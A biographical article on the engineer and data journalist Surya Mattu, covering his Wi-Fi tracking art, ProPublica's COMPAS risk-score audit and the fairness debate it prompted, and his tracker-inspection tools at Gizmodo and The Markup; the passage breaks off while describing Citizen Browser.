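# Surya Mattu: engineer, artist and data journalist

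## Engineering, art and the way into journalism, 2010 to 2015

Surya Mattu is an engineer, artist and data journalist who lives in Brooklyn, New York. He builds tools that show from the outside what hidden software records about people and how it treats them. He now works as an engineer at Bloomberg News, where he helps reporters with investigations.

Mattu earned a Master of Engineering in electronics and communication from the University of Nottingham in England in 2010, according to David Krakow's *The Inception of CITP's Digital Witness Lab*. In 2014 he earned a Master of Professional Studies from the Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP) at New York University's Tisch School of the Arts, where he made technical projects from an artist's point of view. Mattu told Krakow that he "gave up this lucrative engineering career to do art" and later found a middle ground in journalism,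 where he could keep the storytelling and reach a broader audience.

He left engineering gradually. In March 2015 Data & Society (2015), a research institute then about a year old, introduced him as a research fellow at ITP and an employee of Bell Labs, then the research arm of the telecommunications company Alcatel-Lucent. A patent application that the company's lawyers filed on 31 March 2015 gives some idea of his work there. *Proximity-Based Localization of Wireless Tags Based on Wireless Gateway Association Information* (Huang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016), which lists Mattu as one of six inventors, describes a small radio tag for keeping track of a purse, a hospital bed or a person. The tag normally broadcasts a beacon, which any gateway in range can pick up and pass to a location server. When the tag meets a trusted gateway, such as one on a list its owner has approved, it connects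 and reports its position over that link. Mattu was helping to design this system in the same period in which he made art about how the radio signals from phones expose their owners.

He also taught. The School for Poetic Computation's *Surya Mattu* lists him as a teacher in spring 2015, and NYU Tisch's *Surya Mattu* lists a course at ITP called Radio-Ga-Ga.

### The Wi-Fi thesis

Mattu's 2014 ITP thesis, *From the Dark*, dealt with a side effect of how phones and laptops find Wi-Fi. A device keeps a list of the networks it has joined so that it can rejoin them automatically. While its Wi-Fi is on but not connected, it sends out short packets, called probe requests, that can contain the names of networks on that list. It sends these names regardless of its location, so it is as likely to broadcast the name of a hotel's network in another country as the name of its home network. It stops only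 when it finds a network to join. The packets are unencrypted, and any nearby receiver listening on the right channel can record them.

On his page about *From The Dark*, Mattu explains this with an imaginary student, Bob, who has used the Wi-Fi at New York University and at a nearby Starbucks. Bob's phone then broadcasts both network names wherever he goes, so anyone listening learns two places where he spends time.

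Companies were already using these packets to sell location tracking to shops, and Mattu names Euclid Analytics and Density as examples. Each packet carried the device's MAC address, a hardware identifier that was then unique to the device. A company would put several routers in a shop and compare how strongly each one received the signal to locate the phone. Mattu also took the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency as proof that the government used the technique. He objected that companies and the state gained from the data, while the people who produced it got nothing directly. He set out to build an open-source tool that would track people in the same way and give them the results.

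Mattu learned of the leak from a paper, he told Angie Waller in *Surya Mattu*, an interview for the Walker Art Center. SensePost's *Snoopy*, a tracking system that the security company described in 2012, already used scattered sensors to send the time, MAC address, network name, coordinates and signal strength of every probe request to a central server. It could also profile the owners of the devices from the network names. Mattu's contribution was to show people their own data. At ITP he knew many of the people within range of his receiver, so he could match lists of network names to individuals and make what he called "portraits" of their movements. He said he could tell from a Wi-Fi history that someone had been to a conference, or that two people were dating. People who saw their own lists reacted viscerally, he told Waller, though they had no interest in the Wi-Fi protocol.

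In *From The Dark*, his entry for ITP's spring show, Mattu gave the thesis the motto "Anonymous data is a myth". On his page about a later version of the work, he wrote more cautiously that it is hard to establish a person's identity from the network names but fairly easy to guess what sort of person it is. Both can be true, because how much a list of these names reveals depends on who reads it. A stranger learns that the phone's owner goes to certain conferences and stays at certain hotels, and an acquaintance may be able to add the name. Manufacturers have since introduced countermeasures to the technique, and researchers have responded with new ways of recognising individual devices.

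Mattu once misidentified a computer's owner from its Wi-Fi history, and the mistake changed his career. Sitting at ITP one day, he noticed a computer that had previously joined the networks at a recent technology conference and at the home of the writer Cory Doctorow. He knew that his adviser, Gilad Lotan, had been to both places, so he emailed Lotan to say that he had noticed him in the building and to suggest a meeting. The computer belonged to Lotan's partner, the technology researcher danah boyd (who writes her name in lower case). Lotan forwarded the email to boyd, who was just starting Data & Society, and she invited Mattu to apply for a fellowship there.

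The fellowship began in September 2015. Mattu planned to study the technology and politics of the radio spectrum, particularly how Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile-phone signals can be used to track people, and to write open-source tools. His research interests were still close to his thesis, but several other fellows worked on subjects he would soon take up. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler was trying to define fairness formally, to stop machine learning from repeating prejudiced decisions. The ethnographer Angèle Christin was comparing how algorithms changed the work of judges and journalists, and the artist Mimi Onuoha was studying crowdsourced data collection.

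Again through boyd, he met Julia Angwin, a reporter at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. Mattu told Waller that he had no plans to be a journalist at the time and had not imagined that his work could be useful to one. By the spring of 2016, his speaker page for re:publica, a conference in Berlin, listed him as a contributing researcher at ProPublica as well as a fellow. His work with Angwin there became part of Machine Bias, a series on discrimination by algorithms.

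### Unfit Bits and other art works

*Unfit Bits* (2015), which Mattu made with the artist Tega Brain, is a fictional start-up that satirises insurers and employers who had begun to reward people for sharing fitness data. It offers ways to make a fitness wearable, such as a Fitbit, count steps that nobody has taken. Brain and Mattu listed real cases in their Berlin talk *Unfit Bits* (2016), which they gave in the style of a sales pitch. The life insurer John Hancock offered a discount to customers who wore a device and walked about 10,000 steps a day. A Russian bank paid wearers higher interest on savings, and Oral Roberts University in Oklahoma counted fitness data towards students' grades. The American retailer Target had distributed 300,000 devices to its staff.

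Brain and Mattu bought several wearables and found that they could see only the manufacturer's calculations, such as steps and calories, and not the raw sensor readings. So they built a simple open-source wearable that did show the raw readings and compared it with the commercial ones. They then attached the devices to things that move.

| What moved the device | Steps on the Fitbit | Steps on the Jawbone |
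|---|---|---|
| Electric drill | 33 | 25 |
| Bicycle wheel | 22 | 11 |

They attributed this to each company filtering the signal in its own way, though they could only infer that without the companies' code. They gave only one figure for each test, so the results don't establish how far either device errs in ordinary use, but they do show that a person's step count, and with it a discount, could depend on the brand. A swinging motion that gradually died away gave the best results across different makes, so they chose a kind of desktop pendulum as their "product", with an ashtray in the edition for smokers.

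The satire made a serious argument about fairness. Taxi drivers, accountants and people with physical disabilities may be unable to walk 10,000 steps a day, so a discount for those who can leaves them paying more. A device that counts steps may also let employers see how well their employees sleep. More accurate sensors would not help people who cannot walk that far, and would give employers more information. An insurer could argue that better sensors will stop the cheating, and Brain and Mattu partly conceded this when they noted that newer wearables also measured the pulse, which a pendulum cannot produce.

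The Berlin exhibition *Nervous Systems*, at the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, was showing *Unfit Bits* at the time of the talk. The work later appeared in The Glass Room, an exhibition about personal data, where it presented a metronome as another way to fake exercise.

Mattu also brought his Wi-Fi thesis work into a museum with *Last Seen* (2016), part of *Astro Noise*, the first solo museum exhibition by Laura Poitras, the filmmaker to whom Snowden had given his documents. The exhibition ran in New York from 5 February to 1 May 2016 (Whitney Museum, *Laura Poitras*, 2016). Shimrit Lee, who reviewed it, writes that visitors lay down in a dark room and looked up at films of the night sky over countries where the United States carried out drone strikes. In the last room they saw a live picture of the people now lying in that dark room, along with a stream of data from visitors' phones. Lee credits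 the installation to Poitras. On his page for *Last Seen*, Mattu describes his contribution as the Wi-Fi "sniffer", the software that collected the data.

*Skylift*, from the same year, reversed the technique by sending false Wi-Fi signals to phones. A phone works out its position partly from the MAC addresses of nearby routers, so copying the signals from one place can make a phone elsewhere report that it is there. In a gallery in Nantes, the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik had rebuilt the room in the Ecuadorian embassy in London where Julian Assange of WikiLeaks was living. *Skylift* rebroadcast Wi-Fi signals recorded at the embassy, so visitors' phones in Nantes gave their location as London. Artists for Assange's *Surya Mattu* credits Mattu alone, but the artist Adam Harvey told Clara Herrmann (2017), in *SkyLift V0.3*, that he and Mattu made the first version together. Harvey acknowledged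 that it cost about $50, took hours to set up, and relied on a flaw that a researcher at ETH Zurich had reported in 2008. He later developed a version that cost about $5.

*Surya Mattu*, a profile by the American arts funder United States Artists, also lists the Victoria and Albert Museum, the Museum of Art and Design and Bitforms Gallery among the places that have shown his work.

### Testing software from the outside

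With the drill and the bicycle wheel, Brain and Mattu had encountered a problem that recurs in Mattu's journalism. A company owns the program that turns movement into steps, and the customer sees only the step count. In *CITP Launches the Digital Witness Lab*, an interview published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in November 2022, Mattu gave more serious examples: a housing advertisement that excludes people by demographic group, a program that screens job applications and lets only one type of person through, and a risk score that penalises Black defendants. He said no regulation required the companies to reveal how such systems work or what results they produce at scale.

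One obstacle is that the code is a trade secret. Another is that thousands of people each know only their own result, so a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the program rejects most women.

An algorithm audit gets around the first obstacle by dealing with the second. It tests what an automated system does to different people by examining its outputs, usually without access to its code. The auditor either feeds the system inputs that differ in one respect and compares the outputs, or collects the results that real people received and compares one group with another. A difference between the groups is evidence of the system's effects, but it does not by itself show the cause, which may be a rule that somebody wrote, a pattern in old data or the choices of the customers who use the system. Many disputes over audits are about what caused the difference.

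Trackers are a type of hidden software that is easier to observe. A tracker is code in a website or app that reports a visitor's behaviour, often to another company. Its reports have to leave the visitor's device, so anyone who records the outgoing traffic can see where they go and often what they contain, but not what the recipient does with the information. Mattu later built two tools on this principle, Herbivore for home networks and Blacklight for websites.

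In the Princeton interview, Mattu named three sources of data for his investigations, each with its own gaps, and said he usually combined them.

- Data donation means that volunteers let researchers collect data from their own accounts or devices. It shows what real people received, but volunteers are seldom typical, so it cannot safely show what everyone else received.
- In automated collection a program visits websites or queries a service and records the response. It can repeat the same test thousands of times under the same conditions, but a scripted visitor may not get what a person with years of history on the service would get.
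- Public records requests oblige government bodies to hand over documents and data. They can show what an agency put into a system and got out of it, but they do not reach what a private company keeps to itself.

The limit on public records matters less when the government is the customer. American courts had bought risk scores from private companies, and the government held the scores of individual defendants, though not the software that produced them.

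## Auditing algorithms at ProPublica, 2015 to 2017

ProPublica obtained one set of these risk scores through a public records request, and Mattu was on the team that analysed them, as a contributing researcher alongside Angwin, the data editor Jeff Larson and the reporting fellow Lauren Kirchner. The scores came from COMPAS, commercial software from Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The main story, *Machine Bias*, appeared on 23 May 2016 with Mattu third of four in the byline. He is second in the byline of the technical account, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Neither article specifies which parts of the work were his.

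Northpointe calculated the scores from the answers to 137 questions. Defendants answered some, and officials filled in others from criminal records. None of the questions was about race, but they included whether a parent had ever gone to jail and how many of the defendant's friends took drugs. The company kept the exact calculation secret. Its co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that leaving out items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, makes a score less accurate.

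Courts used the scores in decisions about bail, treatment and sometimes prison. In one Wisconsin case, the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail for a man who stole a lawnmower and some tools. The judge saw the man's scores, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. Brennan later testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the scores.

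### Scores and later arrests in Broward County

The team chose Broward County, Florida, because it is a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office provided scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and the team kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, dated up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Wrongly entered names and dates caused some false matches. The team found an error rate of 3.75% in a random sample of 400 cases.

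For most of the analysis, the team defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, the period that Northpointe's guide specified. The team did not count traffic tickets, some violations of local ordinances or arrests for missing a court hearing. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because the police miss many offences and sometimes arrest innocent people.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The team combined medium and high into one "higher risk" category because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies took more interest in both than in low scores. Of the people rated higher risk, 61% reoffended. Only 20% of those rated higher risk for violent crime were later arrested for one.

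ProPublica presented these two figures as how often COMPAS was right, but they leave out everyone rated low risk. With those people included, COMPAS was right for about 65% of defendants. The 20% figure also looks worse than it is because violent crime is rare. Only 11% of the defendants in that part of the study had a new arrest for a violent crime, and those rated higher risk were about two and a half times as likely to have one as those rated low risk.

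The study became famous for finding that the error rates of the risk ratings differed widely between Black and white defendants. The team calculated two error rates for 7,214 defendants of all races. The false positive rate is the share of people rated higher risk among those who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share rated low risk among those who did.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
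|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Rated higher risk among these (false positive rate) | 805 (44.9%) | 349 (23.5%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Rated low risk among these (false negative rate) | 532 (28.0%) | 461 (47.7%) |

*Machine Bias* opened with two arrests that fitted the pattern. COMPAS gave a risk score of 8 to a Black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and had a few juvenile misdemeanours on her record. Two years later, she had no new charges. COMPAS gave a 3 to a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery. He was soon back in prison for a large theft.

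Black defendants in the data also had longer criminal records and reoffended more often, which might have explained their higher scores. To test this, the team used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. After adjusting for criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending, the team found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

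### Two measures of fairness

Northpointe published a 37-page rebuttal in July 2016. In *Response to ProPublica*, a summary issued under its later name, equivant, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that the scores are racially biased. It mainly argued that a given rating indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending for both races. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe considered this the right test because a judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend. It attributed the gap in error rates to the two groups' different score distributions.

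Both sets of figures are correct, and an invented example shows how that is possible. In each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those rated higher risk reoffend and 30% of those rated low risk do, so the score is equally reliable for both groups. The only difference is that more people in group A get the higher rating.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk | 60, of whom 36 reoffend | 30, of whom 18 reoffend |
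| Rated low risk | 40, of whom 12 reoffend | 70, of whom 21 reoffend |
| Total who reoffend | 48 | 39 |
| False positive rate | 24 of 52 (46%) | 12 of 61 (20%) |
| False negative rate | 12 of 48 (25%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |

These error rates are close to the real ones in Broward County, though the score in the example treats both groups alike. The general rule follows from the definitions. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends and *v* the share of its higher-risk members who reoffend. Then:

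false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − false negative rate)

If *v* is the same for two groups and *p* is not, the two error rates cannot both match unless the score never wrongly flags anyone or catches no reoffenders. A designer could equalise the error rates by setting a different cut-off for each group, but the same rating would then mean a different chance of reoffending in each group. The COMPAS dispute prompted the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova to prove in 2016 that this conflict exists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the case to explain the conflict and concludes that both sides were right.

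ProPublica replied the same month that the errors look different to a defendant, who may lose his freedom because of a wrong rating. It quoted Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. Northpointe had also objected to merging medium and high scores. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that counting only high scores widened the gap, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to score high.

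The replies also contained two mistakes about the team's own figures. ProPublica wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of the Black defendants it rated higher risk and 23% of the white ones, but those are the shares misclassified among defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants rated higher risk, the shares are 37% and 41%. ProPublica also claimed that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. Its table showed that 59% of the white defendants and 63% of the Black defendants reoffended, so COMPAS was slightly more reliable for Black defendants on the measure that Northpointe preferred.

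### Reanalyses of the data

The team published its data and code, and outside researchers soon examined them. In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which applied the standards psychologists use to test exams for bias. Under these standards, a difference in average scores is not bias if the scores predict equally well for each group. They found that 73% of white and 75% of Black defendants rated high risk were rearrested, as were 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants rated low risk. They also estimated that, for both races, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time.

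They also argued that ProPublica should not have tested the reoffending scores on people awaiting trial, because Northpointe had developed the scores for people on probation or parole. That is a fair criticism of Broward County, which gave judges the scores at that stage, but a weak criticism of an audit that tested how the county used the software. They objected more convincingly that the team had treated a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance as a real difference.

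Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a serious error in the data that nobody in this exchange had noticed. The team had applied the two-year limit inconsistently. The arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so people assessed after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. The team removed these people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the data.

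Correcting this lowers the share of all defendants who reoffended from 45.1% to 36.2%. Among those rated higher risk, it falls from 61% to 52%, so nearly half the people COMPAS flagged did not reoffend. The racial gap in errors remains. The false positive rates stay the same because they involve only people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others.

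One of ProPublica's replies to Northpointe holds up less well under Barenstein's corrected figures. ProPublica had argued that COMPAS underestimated white defendants' risk of reoffending, because it rated 35% of them higher risk and 39% reoffended. The corrected shares are about 32% and 30%, so the underestimate disappears.

The regression is the most doubtful part of the study. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula and found that the score seems to fall steeply with age among young adults and more slowly later. ProPublica's regression used three broad age groups, which miss most of that change. The median age in the data was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so some of the effect of age could have shown up as an effect of race.

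Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. COMPAS had gaps of about 20 points, and a simple model using age and prior offences had gaps as large. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history. They could not confirm this without the formula, and they considered its secrecy a worse problem than unfairness under any particular definition. They cite Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form, and who could not show how much the error had changed his score.

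Recent work has not settled whether race affects the scores. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies three causal inference methods to the COMPAS data and reports racial bias of 12% to 19% against Black and Hispanic people. Such an estimate has to compare people who are alike in everything else that goes into the score. ProPublica's data lack the questionnaire answers on work, education and drug use, so it is hard to tell an effect of race from an effect of unemployment.

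Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, instead compared rearrests among people with the same rating. They found no racial difference among defendants rated medium or high risk. Among those rated low risk, Black defendants were rearrested more often, by up to 6.5 percentage points. This difference became statistically detectable after about nine months and persisted among people with identical scores. If anything, a low score understated a Black defendant's chance of another arrest. Han and colleagues suggest unequal access to housing, jobs and support as a cause, and mention that differences in law enforcement may contribute, but their data could not test either explanation.

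The study still shows that in Broward County, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. It does not show that COMPAS would have scored the same person differently if their race had been different, or how much harm the wrong ratings did. ProPublica found only a slight correlation between scores and time in jail before trial, and the judge who oversaw most of the county's release hearings said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Barenstein cites later work by the economist Bo Cowgill that found a noticeable effect at the boundaries between risk categories.

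It had more influence on research than in Broward County. Barenstein wrote in 2019 that the team's data had become perhaps the most widely used dataset in the study of algorithmic fairness.

### Facebook's categories

In September 2016 ProPublica began Breaking the Black Box, a series of experiments that let readers examine algorithms themselves. Mattu co-wrote the opening article, *What Facebook Knows About You*, which came with a Chrome extension. ProPublica credits the extension to its reporters without naming the builder.

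Facebook assigned interests to its users so that advertisers could choose whom to reach, and it listed each user's interests on a page deep in the settings. The extension displayed this list, let users rate its accuracy and gave them the option of sending it to ProPublica without identifying details. This data donation was useful because each person could see only their own list. Some guesses were odd. Nieman Lab's *ProPublica's new Chrome extension wants to decipher what Facebook thinks it knows* (2016) quotes a user whose supposed interests included soft drinks and the Communist Party of China.

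ProPublica's *Facebook Ad Categories* reports that readers sent in 52,235 different categories. The team also collected the categories offered to advertisers on Facebook's ad-buying site and compared the two sets. Angwin, Parris and Mattu reported in *Facebook Doesn't Tell Users Everything It Really Knows About Them* that Facebook was buying data about people's incomes, the restaurants they visited and the number of credit cards they held, and gave users little sign of it. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and ProPublica called the exercise "very-unscientific". This limitation would affect an estimate of how common an interest was more than it affects the finding that Facebook sold advertisers types of information that it did not show to users.

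The extension played only a small part in the best-known Facebook story of that autumn, ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, which Angwin and Parris wrote without Mattu in October 2016. They cited the nearly 50,000 categories collected by then to show how finely Facebook sorted its users, but their main evidence was an ad they bought. They placed it in Facebook's housing categories, aimed it at people looking for a home and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes.

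The US Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing ads that express a preference based on race. Facebook answered that its policies banned discrimination and that "ethnic affinity" was not race, since it inferred the category from the pages and posts a person had liked. It also defended exclusion as a normal way to test advertising, for example by comparing an English campaign that left out Hispanic users with a Spanish one. But a category that roughly tracked race was enough for an advertiser who wanted to keep Black families away from a flat. ProPublica clarified that the ad it bought was not for an actual home, so the test showed what Facebook permitted but not how often landlords had excluded people this way.

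ProPublica (2017) reported that the US housing department began examining Facebook's practices after the story. Facebook withdrew the ethnic categories from some kinds of advertising, but The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) calls the company's response piecemeal. Software can still find a similar audience after a category is removed. *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* describes research that found racial bias in Lookalike Audience and Special Ad Audience, two tools that searched for users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers.

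In June 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice. It agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience and to build a system to reduce differences between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people Facebook showed it to. The agreement was due to run until June 2026.

### Pricing studies and the Pulitzer Prize

Mattu also shared bylines on several of ProPublica's pricing studies. They covered the Princeton Review's online tutoring (2015), Amazon's favouring of its own offers (2016), and car insurers that charged more in minority neighbourhoods than in white ones with similar risk (2017).

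The Machine Bias series made Mattu, Angwin, Larson, Kirchner and Parris finalists for the 2017 Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting. Some biographies of Mattu give the year as 2016, when most of the articles appeared.

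## Surveillance and platform investigations at Gizmodo and The Markup, 2017 to 2022

Mattu next worked as the data reporter on the Special Projects Desk of Gizmodo, a technology news site. He also worked as a researcher at the MIT Media Lab and then spent time at Eyebeam, a centre for art and technology in New York, before joining The Markup, a new nonprofit newsroom, in September 2018. At ProPublica he had mostly studied what companies concluded about people, but he now turned to how people's data leaves their homes or browsers.

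He began with Herbivore (2017), a program that lists the devices on a local network and shows the traffic they send. He named it after Carnivore, the FBI's interception software of the late 1990s, and gave it a friendly dinosaur as its icon. He told Waller that in demonstrations he would show people the web addresses an app contacted and ask them to guess the app. One app that made more than 60 requests was a subway map full of ads. Instagram still sent pictures unencrypted at the time, so Herbivore could display the ones other people on the same network were viewing.

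### The House That Spied on Me

In December 2017 the Gizmodo reporter Kashmir Hill filled her one-bedroom flat in San Francisco with internet-connected devices, including an Amazon Echo speaker, lights, a coffee maker, a baby monitor, a toothbrush, a television and a bed. Mattu, who was in New York, recorded the devices' network traffic for two months. Hill and Mattu describe the results in alternating passages of Gizmodo's *The House That Spied on Me* (2018).

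Mattu built a Wi-Fi router from a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and mailed it to Hill. She plugged it into her existing router and connected the devices to the Pi's network. Mattu explained in a follow-up for Gizmodo that a script on the Pi captured the traffic and streamed it to Amazon's cloud, where another program sorted the details into a database. He told the devices apart by their MAC addresses, and Hill noted when she connected and used them. Both could watch the traffic live, so Hill could use a device and immediately see the resulting data.

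Most of the traffic was encrypted, and Mattu left it that way so that the devices would work as they would in any home. He relied on the metadata, which showed which device was sending data, when, how much and to what server. That was enough to work out much of the family's routine. The Echo usually began streaming music between 6 and 8 in the morning, when the family got up, and played ambient sounds between 6 and 8 in the evening, when Hill put her one-year-old to bed. The toothbrush sent a recognisable signal whenever Hill used it, and Mattu imagined an insurer offering cheaper dental cover in exchange for that data. *Unfit Bits* had presented a similar scenario with step counts.

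The router recorded network traffic in every hour of the two months, even when the family was away. The coffee maker normally contacted its server a few times a day, but on one day in January it tried more than 2,000 times because the server was down.

Mattu learned more from unencrypted traffic. Hulu did not encrypt its streams, so he could see which programmes the family watched. The television also sent the programme names to two audience-measurement services, one of them owned by Nielsen. Netflix encrypted its video but not its images, so Mattu could see what it was recommending to the family.

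Mattu had a somewhat better view of the home than Comcast, Hill's internet provider, although he wrote that their views were the same. MAC addresses do not travel beyond the home router, so a provider would have to guess the device from the server it contacted, and most of these devices used Amazon's servers. Hill's notes also helped him interpret the patterns. However, he monitored only the two standard channels for web traffic and missed the bed, which used another. The experiment covered one household and shows what someone in Mattu's position could infer, rather than what Comcast did infer. Hill and Mattu also presented it as a TED talk, *What Your Smart Devices Know (And Share) About You*.

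### Facebook's objection to the People You May Know tool

Gizmodo was also investigating how Facebook chose the people it suggested as friends. In January 2018, Gizmodo released a program it had built, the PYMK Inspector, which logged in to a user's account and saved every suggestion to the user's own computer.

According to Gizmodo, a Facebook spokesperson contacted the publication the day after the tool's release and said it broke the company's terms because it asked for users' passwords. Facebook wanted Gizmodo to shut the tool down and delete the data. Gizmodo answered that it could do neither, because the code was open source and the data was on users' computers. Facebook's head of platform policy then told Gizmodo to remove the tool from the code-sharing site GitHub within a week.

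Gizmodo changed the tool so that people logged in on Facebook's own page. Facebook still refused to approve it, this time because its rules banned all automated data collection. The earlier objection about passwords had some merit, since people who get used to typing their passwords into other programs are easier to trick. But the ban would have stopped users from automatically recording their own suggestions, however safely they did it. Facebook dropped the matter around March 2018, when the scandal broke over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook profiles. The tool was still available that August.

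On 6 August 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, wrote to Facebook on behalf of Hill and four other journalists and researchers. It asked the company to add a "safe harbor" to its terms for public-interest work that also protected users' privacy. This would have permitted automated data collection and test accounts under invented names. Facebook's head of news partnerships acknowledged that Facebook's restrictions sometimes hindered such work, but pointed journalists to the company's own data tools. More than 200 researchers backed the proposal in 2019. Facebook eventually rejected it, according to the Knight Institute's *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research* (2020).

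Mattu was the institute's resident technologist in 2019 and 2020, while he was working at The Markup.

### Blacklight

Blacklight, which The Markup launched on 22 September 2020, is a public tool that checks any website for trackers. Julia Angwin, a co-founder of The Markup, first suggested it to Mattu as an internal tool for a census of online tracking, but he argued for something readers could use themselves. He told her in The Markup's *Big Tech Needs Persistent Monitoring* (2021) that he had learned from the Wi-Fi thesis that people pay attention when the data is about their own lives, and that a census "was just not personal". He led the team that spent 18 months building Blacklight.

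When someone enters a website's address, Blacklight opens a fresh browser on a cloud server and loads the site's homepage and one other page chosen at random. It records which scripts run and where the browser sends data. It then looks up the outside companies in a list maintained by the search engine DuckDuckGo and runs seven tests. The Markup's *How We Built a Real-time Privacy Inspector* (2020) describes these tests and gives results for the 81,617 of the 100,000 most popular websites that loaded successfully.

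| Kind of tracking | How Blacklight tests for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party cookies: identifiers that another company stores in the browser | Checks whether the cookie comes from a different domain | Median of 3 per site |
| Ad trackers | Compares outgoing requests with public lists of tracking addresses | Median of 7 per site |
| Key logging: capturing text before the visitor submits it | Types invented details into forms, never submits them, and looks for them in outgoing data | 4% of sites |
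| Session recording: recording clicks, scrolling and typing | Looks for scripts from known recording companies | 15% |
| Canvas fingerprinting: drawing a hidden image that each device renders slightly differently | Looks for scripts that draw such an image and read it back | 6% |
| Meta Pixel (then the Facebook pixel) | Looks for data sent to Facebook in the pixel's format | 30% |
| Google Analytics' advertising feature | Looks for requests to Google's ad service with an account number | 50% |

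Only 13% of the sites loaded no third-party cookies or tracking requests. The Markup's *What They Know … Now* (2020) compares the figure for session recording with that of a 2017 Princeton study, which found the practice on less than 1% of 50,000 popular sites. The two surveys may not have counted the same thing, because Blacklight counts every site that loads a recording script, even though companies usually record only a sample of visits.

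The team rescanned 1,000 of the sites from a home connection in New York to check whether sites reacted differently to a visit from a cloud server. The cloud scans had found slightly more of everything, including key logging on 6% of the sites, compared with 4% from home. A scan also doesn't show why a site uses a technique. Banks use fingerprinting against fraud, and a search box may send each keystroke to suggest results. The Markup therefore advised people to treat a scan as a first inspection.

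Mattu and the reporter Aaron Sankin used Blacklight to investigate sites whose visitors had particular reason to want privacy. They found third-party trackers on the sites of 80 American abortion providers, and more than 100 sites for groups such as undocumented immigrants and victims of abuse sent visitor data to advertising companies. Many operators did not know this was happening. The volunteer who built a site for transgender members of the US military thought she had allowed three trackers, but a free comments box had brought in 21 more advertising companies, and she removed it. Other operators accepted the tracking because they found the tools useful. A director of a site that helps victims of domestic violence find shelters told The Markup (2020) that social media tools helped the site reach those victims.

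Sankin's interviews also led Mattu to change the software. Website operators kept telling Sankin that they used only Google Analytics, and they were surprised to hear of cookies on their sites from Google's advertising arm. Mattu's code already detected those cookies, but he added a separate test for them so that readers would see the connection between the two.

Others have used Blacklight heavily. The Markup's *10 Million Blacklight Scans Later, Here's What You Found* (2023) lists a ProPublica story on online pharmacies selling abortion medication, a Human Rights Watch investigation of educational software and a study of addiction treatment sites. Researchers told Isler (2023), in *We Asked Researchers About How They Use Blacklight*, that they most wanted to follow sites over time and see what European visitors get, but the tool could do neither. The Markup added a bulk scanning tool in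 2024. CalMatters, the California newsroom that now includes The Markup, has since reported more than 18 million scans in total and added tests for TikTok's and X's trackers.

### Citizen Browser

Reporters kept finding discrimination in Facebook's housing ads despite the company's repeated claims to have fixed it. Mattu told Angwin that this convinced him journalists needed to keep monitoring a platform after the first story. He was the lead engineer of Citizen Browser, which The Markup launched in January 2021 to do this kind of monitoring. The project paid a panel of Facebook users to share what the site showed them.

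Panelists installed a desktop application and logged in to Facebook once in a browser that the application controlled. One to three times a day, that browser opened four pages in the background: the news feed, the panelist's groups page, suggested pages and suggested groups. It saved and uploaded each page's code and a screenshot. It did not record how the panelist used Facebook.

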